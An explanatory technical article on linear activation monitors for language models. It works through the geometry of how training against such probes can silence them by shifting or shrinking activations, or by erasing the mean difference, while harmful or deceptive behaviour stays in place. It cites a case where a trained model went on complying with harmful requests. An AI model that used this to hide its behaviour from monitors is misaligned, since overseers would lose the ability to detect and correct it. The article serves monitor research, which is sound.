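# Single-direction and subspace monitors under training pressure

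## Activation monitors and the case for reading more than one direction

An activation monitor is a classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, rather than the answer itself. Developers build such monitors to detect harmful requests, deception and other things that the model's text may not show. The simplest kind measures the activations along a single direction and compares the result with a threshold. Others combine several directions, or several stages of the model's computation. The choice matters most when a developer trains the model to score low on the monitor. Training may then remove the behaviour, or it may leave the behaviour in place and change the activations slightly so that they no longer set off the monitor. The argument for reading more directions is that it should make a real change in behaviour more likely.

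### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for that token, often several thousand long, called the token's activation at that layer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations to general readers as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out.

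The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a monitor that reuses them adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a simple monitor on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for running even a small separate language model over the same text. Text may also be becoming a poorer guide to what a model is doing. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) points out in *Interpretability team priorities update* that capable models now do more of their problem-solving without showing it in their written reasoning, which makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly.

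Activation monitors are already in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that its findings informed the misuse monitors Google DeepMind has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

Geometry gives the easiest picture of what a monitor measures. Write an activation as a vector x with d entries, a point in a space of d dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector u of length one, and the dot product

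u·x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + u_d x_d

is a single number, the distance that x extends along u. Take d = 2, u = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). The dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Now move x to (2.8, 0.4). The dot product is still 2, because the move was at right angles to u. With 4,096 entries there are 4,095 mutually perpendicular directions in which an activation can move without altering its reading along u at all.

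A linear probe turns this into a classifier. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant:

s(x) = w·x + b

The monitor fires when the score s(x) exceeds a threshold τ, and the margin is s(x) − τ. Each token in a text has its own score, and the simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. Kramár and colleagues also tried taking the highest score, because averaging over a very long prompt can dilute the effect of a short harmful passage.

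To find w and b, researchers start from labelled examples: activations xᵢ with yᵢ = 1 where the property is present and yᵢ = 0 where it is absent. One common method is logistic regression. It converts the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and picks the w and b that minimise

L(w, b) = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(w·xᵢ + b) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(w·xᵢ + b)) ]

An example adds little to this sum when the probe's probability agrees with its label, and more as the probe becomes confidently wrong. Wehner and Fritz (2025) fitted their probes this way in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, respond to toxic internet comments, and averaged the activations over each response. A separate text classifier supplied the labels. They trained each probe on 500 examples, using activations from the twentieth layer, where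 toxicity was easiest to separate.

The other common method needs no optimisation. Average the activations of the positive examples to get μ₁, average those of the negative examples to get μ₀, and point the probe from one to the other:

w = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

where the double bars stand for length. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used this difference of class means to find directions along which activations differ between test situations and ordinary deployment. Six datasets and 80 layers gave 480 probes.

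The two methods can produce different "toxicity directions" from the same data, because a difference of means ignores how the entries of an activation vary together, while logistic regression can put less weight on noisy entries. A phrase such as "the direction for deception" is therefore always shorthand for a direction that someone fitted to a particular set of examples with a particular method.

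### What AUROC measures

The usual yardstick for a probe is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simpler meaning than its name: it is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one,

AUROC = P( s(x⁺) > s(x⁻) )

with ties counting one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Suppose three toxic responses score 5, 4 and 2, and three harmless ones score 3, 1 and 0. Of the nine possible pairs, the toxic response comes out higher in eight, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. For a sense of what good probes reach, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated jobs in which an AI agent may be pursuing a hidden side task. The strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977.

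AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a monitor can have an excellent AUROC and still never fire. If 4 is subtracted from all six scores in the example, the AUROC remains 8/9, but a monitor with its threshold at 3.5 goes from catching two of the three toxic responses to catching none. A deployed monitor has to work at one particular threshold, usually a strict one. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, set theirs in testing so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats.

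### Four ways to build the monitor

The designs differ in how many readings the score uses and how it combines them. In the table, x is an activation at one layer and x_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ.

| Design | What it reads | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Single-direction monitor | One direction at one layer | s(x) = w·x + b |
| Probe ensemble | k probes for the same property, sᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ | Average: (1/k) Σᵢ sᵢ(x). Maximum: maxᵢ sᵢ(x) |
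| Subspace monitor | k directions at one layer, jointly | s(x) = g(u₁·x, …, u_k·x) |
| Multi-layer monitor | Activations from several layers | Σ_ℓ w_ℓ·x_ℓ + b, or a combination of one score per layer |

A single linear probe computes one weighted sum of all the activation's entries, so it is a single-direction monitor no matter how many weights it has.

Ensembles need more care than the name suggests, because some of them collapse. The average of k linear scores at the same layer is

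(1/k) Σᵢ (wᵢ·x + bᵢ) = w̄·x + b̄

where w̄ and b̄ are the average weights and the average constant. This is one linear probe again. Averaging a hundred probes may give a better direction, but the monitor still reads only one. The maximum behaves differently: it stays below the threshold only if every probe does. Wehner and Fritz combined ten probes by averaging their probabilities, (1/k) Σᵢ σ(sᵢ(x)). Since the sigmoid is curved, that rule does not reduce to a single direction either.

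In a subspace monitor, the function g takes all k readings together. If g is a plain weighted sum, the monitor reads only one direction, as the average does, so g must be nonlinear for the extra directions to matter. For example, the rule (u₁·x)² + (u₂·x)² gives a high score to any activation with a large component in the plane of u₁ and u₂, whichever way that component points, which no linear probe can do. In practice, g is often a small neural network. One design that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested has 256 hidden units, each of which takes its own weighted sum of the activation, so it reads at most 256 directions at any one layer. Each member of an ensemble is a working detector, but the individual readings in a subspace monitor need not be informative alone.

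Monitors can also draw on several layers at once. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of all layers into one long vector and fit a single linear probe to it. Hollinsworth and colleagues fit a separate probe at each of six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and average the scores of the probes that fitted well enough. One of their more elaborate versions projects the joined activations down to a small number of dimensions, which makes it both a subspace monitor and a multi-layer monitor. A linear probe on the joined vector still uses a single direction, but in a larger space. The parts of that vector cannot vary independently, however, because the model computes each layer's activation from the one before.

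Reading more layers helped when Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract dangerous information from Claude Sonnet 4. Roughly 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe that read all layers, and every probe that read fewer layers did worse. But these attackers could change only their prompts. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* argues that internal probes are hard to fool because a prompt can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. Training isn't limited in this way, since it changes the weights that produce the activations.

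### Training against a monitor

Training a model against a monitor means making a low score on that monitor part of the training objective. Wehner and Fritz use honesty as an example of why this could help. A reader may not be able to tell from the text of an answer whether the model is lying, but a probe on the model's activations might detect it, and penalizing the probe's score could then push the model towards truthfulness. They also warn of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

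Gradient pressure updates the model's weights using the derivative of the monitor's score, so each update moves the activations in a way that lowers the score. Reward pressure uses the score only to change how strongly training reinforces each output the model samples, without taking a derivative through the monitor.

Wehner and Fritz tried a version of each. For gradient pressure they added the probe's output to the ordinary loss,

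L_total = L_LM + λ · p(x)

where L_LM is the loss for predicting text, p(x) is the probability of toxicity according to a frozen probe, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the other version they sampled five responses to each prompt and trained the model to prefer the one with the lowest probe score over the one with the highest. The probe ranked the responses and played no further part in the update.

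The effect of training on a monitor also depends on which model's activations the monitor reads. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probe scores as the reward for teaching a model to retract or correct its own false claims. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the text written by the model being trained, so changes inside the trained model could affect the score only by changing that text. When the monitor reads the model being trained, as with the penalty that Wehner and Fritz used, training can also change the activations themselves to get a better score.

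Suppose that after such training the monitor fires a tenth as often as before. The model may be writing fewer toxic responses, in which case the monitor is correctly firing less often. Only a measure of behaviour that does not depend on the monitor, such as a person or a separate classifier checking the outputs, can establish this.

Alternatively, only the monitor's score may have fallen. The model is as toxic as before, but the activations behind its toxic responses now lie among those behind its harmless ones along w, so the monitor's AUROC drops towards 0.5. This is the most troublesome form of evasion, and changing the threshold can't fix it.

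The remaining possibility is that all the scores have moved together. If training adds the same vector δ to every activation, then

s(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ + b = s(x) + w·δ

and each score changes by the same amount, w·δ. The order of the examples stays as it was and so does the AUROC. Only the threshold is wrong, and moving it by w·δ restores the monitor exactly. A shift of this kind meets the bare definition of evasion, since the score falls and the behaviour stays, but the monitor still separates toxic responses from harmless ones as well as it ever did. A report that gives only the firing rate at the old threshold cannot distinguish a shift from a real loss of separation, and neither of them from an improvement in behaviour.

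Monitors also go stale when nobody is training against them. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) fitted monitors to a model before an update and applied them unchanged afterwards, across 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, type of update, layer and random seed. In a smaller grid of 216 cases, aligning the new activations with the old ones repaired every stale monitor that needed it without any new labels, so the signal had drifted but was still there. A drop in a probe's accuracy after training against it is therefore weak evidence of evasion until someone compares it with the drop in a model that had the same training without the monitor.

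The comparison also depends on which texts are scored. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examined 768 probes when the same model runs under different batch sizes and numerical precisions. The probes were unaffected on a fixed prompt. When the model generated its own text, small numerical differences changed its words, and the monitor's verdicts changed with them. The same caution applies to comparing a model before and after training. Scoring a fixed set of texts with both versions isolates the change in the monitor's reading, while scoring each version's own responses mixes that change with changes in what the model writes.

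### The argument for more directions

A monitor that reads only one direction, w, looks easy to evade. Training has to move the activations behind a toxic response some way along −w, but it can leave everything the model encodes in the thousands of perpendicular directions unchanged. The argument for reading more directions is that each additional one rules out some of these easy evasions, until it is easier for training to remove the behaviour than to hide it from the monitor. This argument has four premises.

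1. Silencing several readings takes a larger change to the activations than silencing one.
2. Several directions carry the monitored property.
3. Silencing some of these directions leaves the others readable.
4. The larger change costs training more than giving up the behaviour would.

Training a model against a monitor that reads many directions, instead of one, is more likely to change the model's behaviour and less likely to change only the monitor's reading.

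The premise about the size of the change concerns how far an activation must move before every probe's reading is below its threshold. That distance depends on the margins and on the angles between the probes' directions. The premise requires a scoring rule under which evading the monitor means lowering each reading below its own threshold, such as taking the maximum over several probes. A plain average of the probes' scores at one layer does not meet this requirement, because lowering the average is enough to evade the monitor.

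Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes on separate samples of data, and the probes pointed in markedly different directions. That alone does not show that the model carries the property along several directions. The argument for reading more than one direction works only if the model's activations also differ along several directions when the behaviour is present, and if those differences are related to the behaviour rather than accidents of the sample. Hollinsworth and colleagues built more expressive probes partly because of recent work suggesting that models may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many linear directions at once.

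The directions must also be separable in the sense of the third premise. If one change to the model's weights suppressed all of them, a monitor that reads fifty directions would be no harder to evade than a monitor that reads one. Separability is related to representational independence, which two directions have when intervening on one does not change how the model uses the other.

The last premise brings in the training objective. Let E(k) be what the model loses on the rest of its objective when training silences k readings and leaves the behaviour in place. Let B be what it loses by giving the behaviour up. Evasion is the cheaper route as long as

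E(k) < B

The first three premises give a reason to expect E(k) to rise with k. The fourth makes the much stronger claim that E(k) exceeds B while k is still small enough for a practical monitor to read that many directions. B can vary enormously. A chat model that insults its users probably gains little from doing so, so B is close to zero. An agent that collects reward by deceiving its graders could lose much of that reward by becoming honest, so B is large. Both E(k) and B also have to account for how readily training finds each route, because gradient descent follows the local slope and never compares two finished models.

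Experiments can test this argument by training two copies of a model equally hard, one against a monitor that reads a single direction and the other against a monitor for the same property that reads many. If the argument is right, then once the two monitors' scores have fallen equally far, the copy trained against many directions should show less of the behaviour on a measure not used in training.

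## The smallest change that silences one probe or many

The first premise is that silencing several probes takes a larger change to the activations than silencing one. If the thresholds stay fixed, adding a probe cannot reduce the smallest change needed, because any change that silences eleven probes also silences the first ten. How much the extra probe increases that change depends mostly on the angles between the probes.

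### One probe

Take a probe whose weight vector u has length one, and an activation x whose score lies above the threshold by a margin m. If training moves the activation to x + δ, the score changes by u·δ, and the probe falls silent once

u·δ ≤ −m

The dot product of δ with a unit vector can't exceed the length of δ, so any displacement that meets this condition has length at least m. The displacement δ = −m u meets it with length exactly m, so the shortest way to silence a probe is to move the activation opposite to the probe's direction. For example, with u = (0.6, 0.8), x = (2, 1) and a threshold of 0.5, the score is 2 and the margin is 1.5. The shortest displacement is (−0.9, −1.2), which takes the activation to (1.1, −0.2) and the score to 0.5.

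If the weight vector w does not have length one, the distance is m/‖w‖. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this formula to find the smallest change that makes an image classifier err. For a nonlinear classifier, it replaces the classifier with its local linear approximation, takes the step the formula gives, and repeats until the label changes. On two large image classifiers, the changes averaged 0.2% to 0.3% of the length of the image vector.

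Many longer displacements work too. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves that a displacement fools a linear classifier exactly when it moves far enough against the weight vector, regardless of any movement at right angles. The result also covers other measures of size. If size means the largest change to any single entry of the activation, the required change is m divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For a unit direction spread evenly over 4,096 entries, each weight has absolute value 1/64 and the sum is 64, so shifting every entry by m/64 against the sign of its weight is enough.

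### Several probes

Now let k probes have unit directions u₁, …, u_k and margins m₁, …, m_k, and let the monitor fire when any of them fires. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses this rule for groups of probes at a single layer. To silence the monitor, δ has to satisfy

uᵢ·δ ≤ −mᵢ for every i

Each condition allows half of the space, and the displacements that silence the monitor are those in all k halves. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, reduced attacks on several linear classifiers to minimising a quadratic function over convex regions of this kind. When the shortest displacement leaves every score exactly at its threshold, it also has a closed formula.

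Put the k directions side by side as the columns of a matrix U, and the margins in a vector **m**. The task is to minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to Uᵀδ = −**m**. Introduce one multiplier per probe, collected in a vector λ, and form

½‖δ‖² + λᵀ(Uᵀδ + **m**)

Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives δ = −Uλ. Substituting this into the constraint gives UᵀUλ = **m**. The matrix G = UᵀU holds the dot products between the probes' directions, with ones on the diagonal, so λ = G⁻¹**m** and

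δ = −U G⁻¹**m**

‖δ‖² = **m**ᵀG⁻¹UᵀU G⁻¹**m** = **m**ᵀG⁻¹**m**

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for the smallest change to an image's representation that sets some concept scores to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

The formula applies when no entry of G⁻¹**m** is negative. If an entry is negative, the smallest displacement that silences some of the probes also silences the rest. With two probes whose directions have cosine c, moving back by m₁ along u₁ also lowers the second score by c·m₁. If m₂ is no larger than that, silencing the second probe requires no further displacement.

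With equal margins m and the same cosine c between every pair, each row of G sums to 1 + (k−1)c. The inverse then takes the vector of equal margins to itself divided by that sum, and

‖δ‖ = m √( k / (1 + (k−1)c) )

| Number of probes k | Cosine 0 | Cosine 0.25 | Cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00m | 1.00m | 1.00m |
| 2 | 1.41m | 1.26m | 1.15m |
| 5 | 2.24m | 1.58m | 1.29m |
| 10 | 3.16m | 1.75m | 1.35m |
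| 100 | 10.00m | 1.97m | 1.41m |
| No limit | No limit | 2.00m | 1.41m |

Ten orthogonal probes force a displacement of 3.16m. Ten probes at cosine 0.25 force 1.75m, and no number of them can force more than 2m. The reason for the ceiling is that directions with a common positive cosine share a component. Each can be written as

uᵢ = √c v + √(1−c) eᵢ

where v is one unit vector common to all the probes and the eᵢ are perpendicular to v and to each other. Moving by m/√c along −v lowers every score by m at once, however many probes there are. At cosine 0.25 this distance is 2m.

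The value 0.25 is the average cosine between the ten toxicity probes that Wehner and Fritz fitted on separate samples, with individual pairs ranging from about 0.17 to 0.33. They took it as a sign of substantial diversity, which should make the probes less likely to share the same failures. A cosine of 0.25 is far from parallel in a space with many dimensions, but it still reduces the smallest change that silences all ten probes from 3.16m to about 1.75m, and adding ninety more probes would raise that figure very little.

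Wehner and Fritz rescaled every entry of the activations to the same spread before fitting, so the cosines describe angles in the rescaled coordinates. Both angles and lengths can differ in the raw activations. The cosines also vary between pairs of probes around their average of 0.25, so silencing ten probes with equal margins m takes a change of length at least 1.75m, and possibly somewhat more.

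### Averaging the scores or taking the highest

An ensemble that averages raw scores is a single linear probe with the averaged weight vector w̄ = (1/k) Σᵢ uᵢ. The cost of silencing it follows from the one-probe formula. The squared length of w̄ is the sum of all the entries of G divided by k², which for a common cosine c is (1 + (k−1)c)/k. If every probe has margin m, so does the average, and the shortest displacement has length

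m / ‖w̄‖ = m √( k / (1 + (k−1)c) )

The shortest change that silences ten probes with equal margins runs opposite to the average of their directions, so a monitor that reads only that average is just as hard to silence as the any-probe rule. A single-direction monitor with a better-chosen direction can therefore achieve the whole gain from 1m to 1.75m.

The comparison gives both rules the same thresholds, but a developer would more likely give them the same false alarm rate. Matching the rates can favour the average by a wide margin. Suppose that harmless activations have independent scores on ten orthogonal probes, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that a toxic response scores 5 on all ten, and that the developer allows false alarms on 0.1% of harmless activations.

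- One probe alone has its threshold at 3.09. The margin is 1.91, and so is the cost of silencing it.
- Under the any-probe rule, each probe may fire on only about 0.01% of harmless activations, which pushes the thresholds up to 3.72. The margins shrink to 1.28 and the cost is 1.28 × 3.16, or about 4.0.
- The average of the ten scores varies much less on harmless activations, so its threshold can sit at 0.98. The cost is 4.02 × 3.16, or about 12.7.

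In this example, the smallest change that silences the monitor reading one direction is three times as large as the smallest change that silences the monitor reading ten. The example favors averaging because every probe is equally informative about the response.

Unequal margins favour the any-probe rule. Write m̄ for the mean of the margins and V for their variance. With a common cosine c, and as long as every constraint binds, the squared cost of the any-probe rule works out to

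k m̄² / (1 + (k−1)c) + k V / (1−c)

The first term is the squared size of the change under the average rule, and the second is the amount added by the spread of the margins. Silencing ten probes at cosine 0.25, five with margin 1.2m and five with 0.8m, takes a change of size 1.90m, compared with 1.75m if all ten had margin m. The upper limit on this size also rises, from twice the common margin to twice the largest one.

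A displacement aimed at the average can also leave individual probes firing. For example, if two orthogonal probes have margins of 3 and 1, a displacement of 2.83 that lowers each score by 2 silences the average rule but leaves the first probe 1 above its threshold. Silencing both probes requires a displacement of 3.16. Perdomo and Singer warn that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective against the individual ones.

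The gap is widest when only one probe recognises a response. If its margin is 5 and nine others sit 1 below their thresholds, the mean margin is −0.4, so the any-probe rule fires and the average rule doesn't. (An average of probabilities has the same weakness in a milder form, since one probe out of ten can add at most 0.1 to it.) Such cases are likely when probes specialise. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) fitted a set of linear constraints to safe and unsafe text and found that different constraints detected different kinds of harm. Specialised probes let the monitor catch a wider range of responses, but if the probes are orthogonal, hiding a response that only one of them catches still takes a displacement equal to that probe's margin, just as it would with no other probes present.

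A monitor can also be fitted using many directions and still read only one. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a detector of hallucinations, meaning statements that the source text does not support. It projects activations with 2,048 to 5,120 entries onto 512 principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most, and fits a logistic regression to the projections. The fitted detector still computes one weighted sum of the original entries, so it is a single-direction monitor.

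### Moving every activation at once

The formulas so far concern one activation, but training changes the weights, which moves all the activations. The simplest change is a constant shift, which adds the same vector to every activation. It lowers all of a linear probe's scores equally, leaving its AUROC unchanged. A shift directly against the probe's direction, by the largest margin among the toxic responses, silences the probe completely.

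Such a shift occurred in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen took a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and trained it against a fixed linear probe for harmfulness. Over the first training steps, the activations behind harmful and benign answers moved together along −w. The harmful ones crossed to the safe side of the threshold, but the two groups stayed separable and the model kept complying with harmful requests. This is unsurprising, because the training objective penalised high scores on the tokens of every answer, including benign ones, so shifting all the activations lowered the penalty without the model having to treat the two groups differently. Wehner and Fritz suspected a similar drop in their toxicity scores.

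With several probes, a single shift can lower each probe's scores by a different amount. Ranking responses by their average score still gives the same order, but ranking them by their maximum score may not. Suppose response A scores 5 and 1 on two probes, and response B scores 2 and 4. A has the higher maximum, 5 against 4. If a shift lowers the first probe's scores by 3 and leaves the second's unchanged, the maxima become 2 for A and 4 for B, so B now ranks higher. Ranking by the maximum does keep the same order if all the probes' scores fall equally, as they do when the shift runs along the common component v of equally correlated probes.

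### A monitor that measures length

The sum-of-squares rule for a subspace monitor, (u₁·x)² + (u₂·x)², extends to k mutually perpendicular directions. Its square root is the length of the activation's projection onto the subspace they span:

r(x) = √( (u₁·x)² + … + (u_k·x)² )

The monitor fires when r exceeds a threshold τ. A displacement δ can shorten the projection by at most ‖δ‖, and moving straight towards the centre achieves this, so the smallest displacement that silences the monitor has length r − τ. The number of directions affects this length only through r and τ. In the example with ten independent scores, the toxic response has r = 15.8, and a threshold of 5.4 gives false alarms on 0.1% of harmless activations. The smallest displacement therefore has length 10.4, compared with 4.0 for the any-probe rule and 12.7 for the average.

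What sets this monitor apart is that a displacement can overshoot. A linear probe stays silent however far the activation moves past the threshold. Here, an activation that moves a distance t towards the centre and beyond is silent only while

r − τ ≤ t ≤ r + τ

which in the example means between 10.4 and 21.3. A constant shift therefore no longer works. Moving everything by 10.4 brings the toxic response inside the threshold, but it takes harmless activations from around the centre to well outside it, and the monitor starts firing on them instead. More generally, no single shift can silence two activations whose projections lie more than 2τ apart.

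Training can still evade the monitor by shrinking the activations' components within the subspace instead of shifting them. If every component falls to a third of its length, the toxic response ends at r = 5.3, just inside the threshold, and the harmless ones move closer to the centre. Because every length shrinks by the same factor, the order of the scores and the AUROC don't change.

Working detectors rarely use the length of the projection alone. *HARP* (2025), another hallucination detector, projects each token's activation onto a subspace, passes the projection to a trained classifier, and takes the highest token score. There is no simple formula for the distance to such a classifier's boundary, but the repeated linear steps of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues can estimate it.

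### What displacement length leaves out

Even the larger displacements are small compared with the ordinary variation of activations. If each of an activation's 4,096 entries has a variance of 1, its typical distance from the average is √4096 = 64, while the displacements in the example ranged from 1.9 to 12.7. Tripling a short displacement may therefore leave it well within the range over which the model's activations normally vary.

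The length of a displacement is also a poor measure of its effect on behaviour. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) added probe directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at five consecutive layers. They scaled each direction so that adding one unit moved the probe's score from its typical value without the behaviour to its typical value with it. They then used arithmetic claims to test the directions for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. Adding one unit along the direction between the class means raised a judge's sycophancy rating from 1.04 to 9.42 out of 10, but also halved the coherence rating. Adding one unit along the logistic regression direction left sycophancy at 1.04, even though this shift also covered the full gap on its own probe.

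A displacement can serve as a defence or as a way to evade a probe. Chen and colleagues find the smallest change to an activation that satisfies all their safety constraints, measured by the sum of the absolute changes, and apply it while the model is writing, which makes attacks succeed much less often. When training moved activations across the fixed harmfulness probe's threshold, the model remained harmful. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues leave the weights alone, so the later layers respond to the altered activation as they would to any other, whereas training can change those layers too. If training shifts every activation at one layer by δ and has the next layer subtract δ, the model behaves exactly as before, whatever the length of δ. E(k), the amount by which evasion worsens the rest of the training objective, can then stay near zero while the displacement grows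 with every added probe.

The displacement −U G⁻¹**m** is a combination of the probes' directions, so it changes nothing perpendicular to them. With ten probes in a space of 4,096 dimensions, that leaves 4,086 dimensions unchanged. If the model also represents the property in those dimensions, its later layers can still use it while all ten probes are silent.

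## When one change blinds every linear probe at a layer

The displacement −U G⁻¹**m** depends on which probes the monitor contains, and its length tends to grow as probes are added. Shifting the average activation behind toxic responses onto the average behind harmless ones instead works against every linear probe at the layer, including probes that nobody has fitted yet. The length of this shift is the distance between the two averages, however many probes the monitor contains. This is the strongest objection to the premise that silencing several readings takes a larger change than silencing one.

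### Equal means and linear guardedness

The objection rests on a theorem from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a paper on concept erasure, the removal of a property such as gender from a model's internal vectors. A property is linearly guarded when no linear predictor can predict it from the activations with lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any loss function that is convex in the prediction, such as the logistic loss. According to the theorem, this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation, or equivalently, when each entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

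With two classes the proof is short. Let y be 1 for toxic responses and 0 for harmless ones, let π be the share of toxic responses, and let μ₁, μ₀ and μ be the mean activations of the toxic responses, the harmless responses and all responses together. Then

Cov(x, y) = π(μ₁ − μ) = π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)

so the covariance is zero exactly when the two class means coincide.

Suppose both classes have the same mean activation μ, and take any linear predictor w·x + b. Its mean score is w·μ + b in both classes. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality implies that the expected loss within each class is at least the loss at this mean score. A predictor that ignores the activation and always outputs w·μ + b achieves exactly that loss, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant.

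For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant on the logistic loss. The constant predictor has w = 0 and assigns every response the probability π. Since this is a minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to w must vanish there. That derivative is

E[(π − y)x] = −Cov(x, y)

so the covariance is zero and the class means are equal.

Now let the class means differ by Δ = μ₁ − μ₀ = (3, 4). A probe along a unit direction u measures an average gap of u·Δ between the classes:

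- along (1, 0) the gap is 3;
- along (0, 1) the gap is 4;
- along (0.6, 0.8), the direction of Δ itself, the gap is 5.

Removing the component along (0.6, 0.8) from every activation makes the difference between the means (0, 0), so all three gaps, and the gap along any other direction, become zero. Removing the component along (0, 1) instead would leave gaps of 3 along (1, 0) and 1.8 along (0.6, 0.8). Belrose and colleagues show that a linear map guards a property exactly when it sends the covariance between activations and labels to zero. This requires removing one direction for a property with two classes, and at most K − 1 directions for a property with K classes.

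Any useful linear probe has its threshold above its average score on harmless responses. Let Δ be the average toxic activation minus the average harmless one. Shifting the average toxic activation by −Δ moves it to the harmless average, which is below the threshold of every such probe, however many the monitor uses. The shortest shift that puts it below every threshold is therefore no longer than ‖Δ‖.

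This is consistent with the change needed to silence k orthogonal probes growing as √k. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared gaps along perpendicular directions add up to at most ‖Δ‖², so k perpendicular probes can each have a gap of g only if g√k ≤ ‖Δ‖. The premise about size therefore holds only until the required change reaches the distance between the means. In the earlier example with ten orthogonal probes, that distance is 15.8. Shifting activations that far is a larger change than silencing the any-probe rule (4.0) or the average rule (12.7) requires, but if the means differ only within those ten directions, the shift also works against any additional linear probe at the layer.

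### Removing one direction or a hundred

Researchers did not always expect one direction to be enough. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which removes a property in rounds:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the property, and scale its weight vector w to length one.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along w, so that x becomes x − (w·x)w.
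3. Fit a new classifier to the altered activations and repeat, until no classifier does better than guessing the most common class.

Every new weight vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. They argued that the repetition is necessary because several directions can each capture part of the property. They tested INLP on GloVe, an older system that assigns one fixed vector to each word. A linear classifier initially separated male-biased words from female-biased words with 100% accuracy, as expected, because the labels came from each word's position along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". After 35 rounds of INLP, accuracy fell to 49.3%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.

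Two years later, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, reached the opposite conclusion with a method called R-LACE. It treats erasure as a game between a linear classifier θ and a projection P that removes k directions:

min over θ, max over P of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

where ℓ is the classifier's loss. INLP removes whichever direction the current classifier relies on. R-LACE looks for the direction whose removal leaves the largest loss even after the classifier has adapted.

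Projection matrices are awkward to search over, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches the larger, convex set of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. It repeatedly takes a gradient step on θ to lower the loss, takes a gradient step on P to raise it, and then replaces P with the nearest matrix in that set.

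On the GloVe vectors, removing a single direction with R-LACE reduced gender prediction accuracy to about 50%. INLP had not reached that level after removing 20 directions. The second test used BERT, an early language model from Google, and short web biographies labeled with gender and profession. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers fitted after each removal, with BERT's weights frozen.

| Directions removed from BERT's vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
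|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.14% |
| 1, by R-LACE | 52.48% | 78.86% |
| 1, by INLP | 98.98% | 79.09% |
| 100, by INLP | 53.21% | 71.94% |
| (Guessing the most common class) | 53.52% | 30.0% |

INLP needed about 100 rounds to do what R-LACE did with one direction, and it hurt profession prediction much more.

### How many working probes can depend on one difference

Suppose each activation has 100 entries, toxic responses average 1 higher than harmless ones on every entry, and each entry varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each entry alone is then a probe with an AUROC above 0.999. The entries correspond to 100 perpendicular directions, and if any 99 of them are deleted, the remaining one works as well as before.

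The class means differ by the vector (1, 1, …, 1), which has length 10. Removing the component along that direction subtracts the average of all 100 entries from each entry. The two classes then have the same mean and the same spread, and none of the 100 probes can tell them apart. Counting the perpendicular probes that work therefore doesn't reveal how many directions someone must remove to defeat them. The ten toxicity probes that Wehner and Fritz fitted, with an average cosine of 0.25, could all depend on a single difference of means.

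INLP is slow because a classifier's best direction is generally not the direction of Δ. If Δ is again (3, 4), and the two entries have standard deviations of 5 and 1 within each class, the best linear classifier weights each entry by its gap divided by its variance. This gives (0.12, 4), which is almost exactly the direction of the second entry. Removing that direction leaves a gap of 2.88 between the means, nearly all of it along the first entry, and the next classifier can use it. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, this can continue for many rounds.

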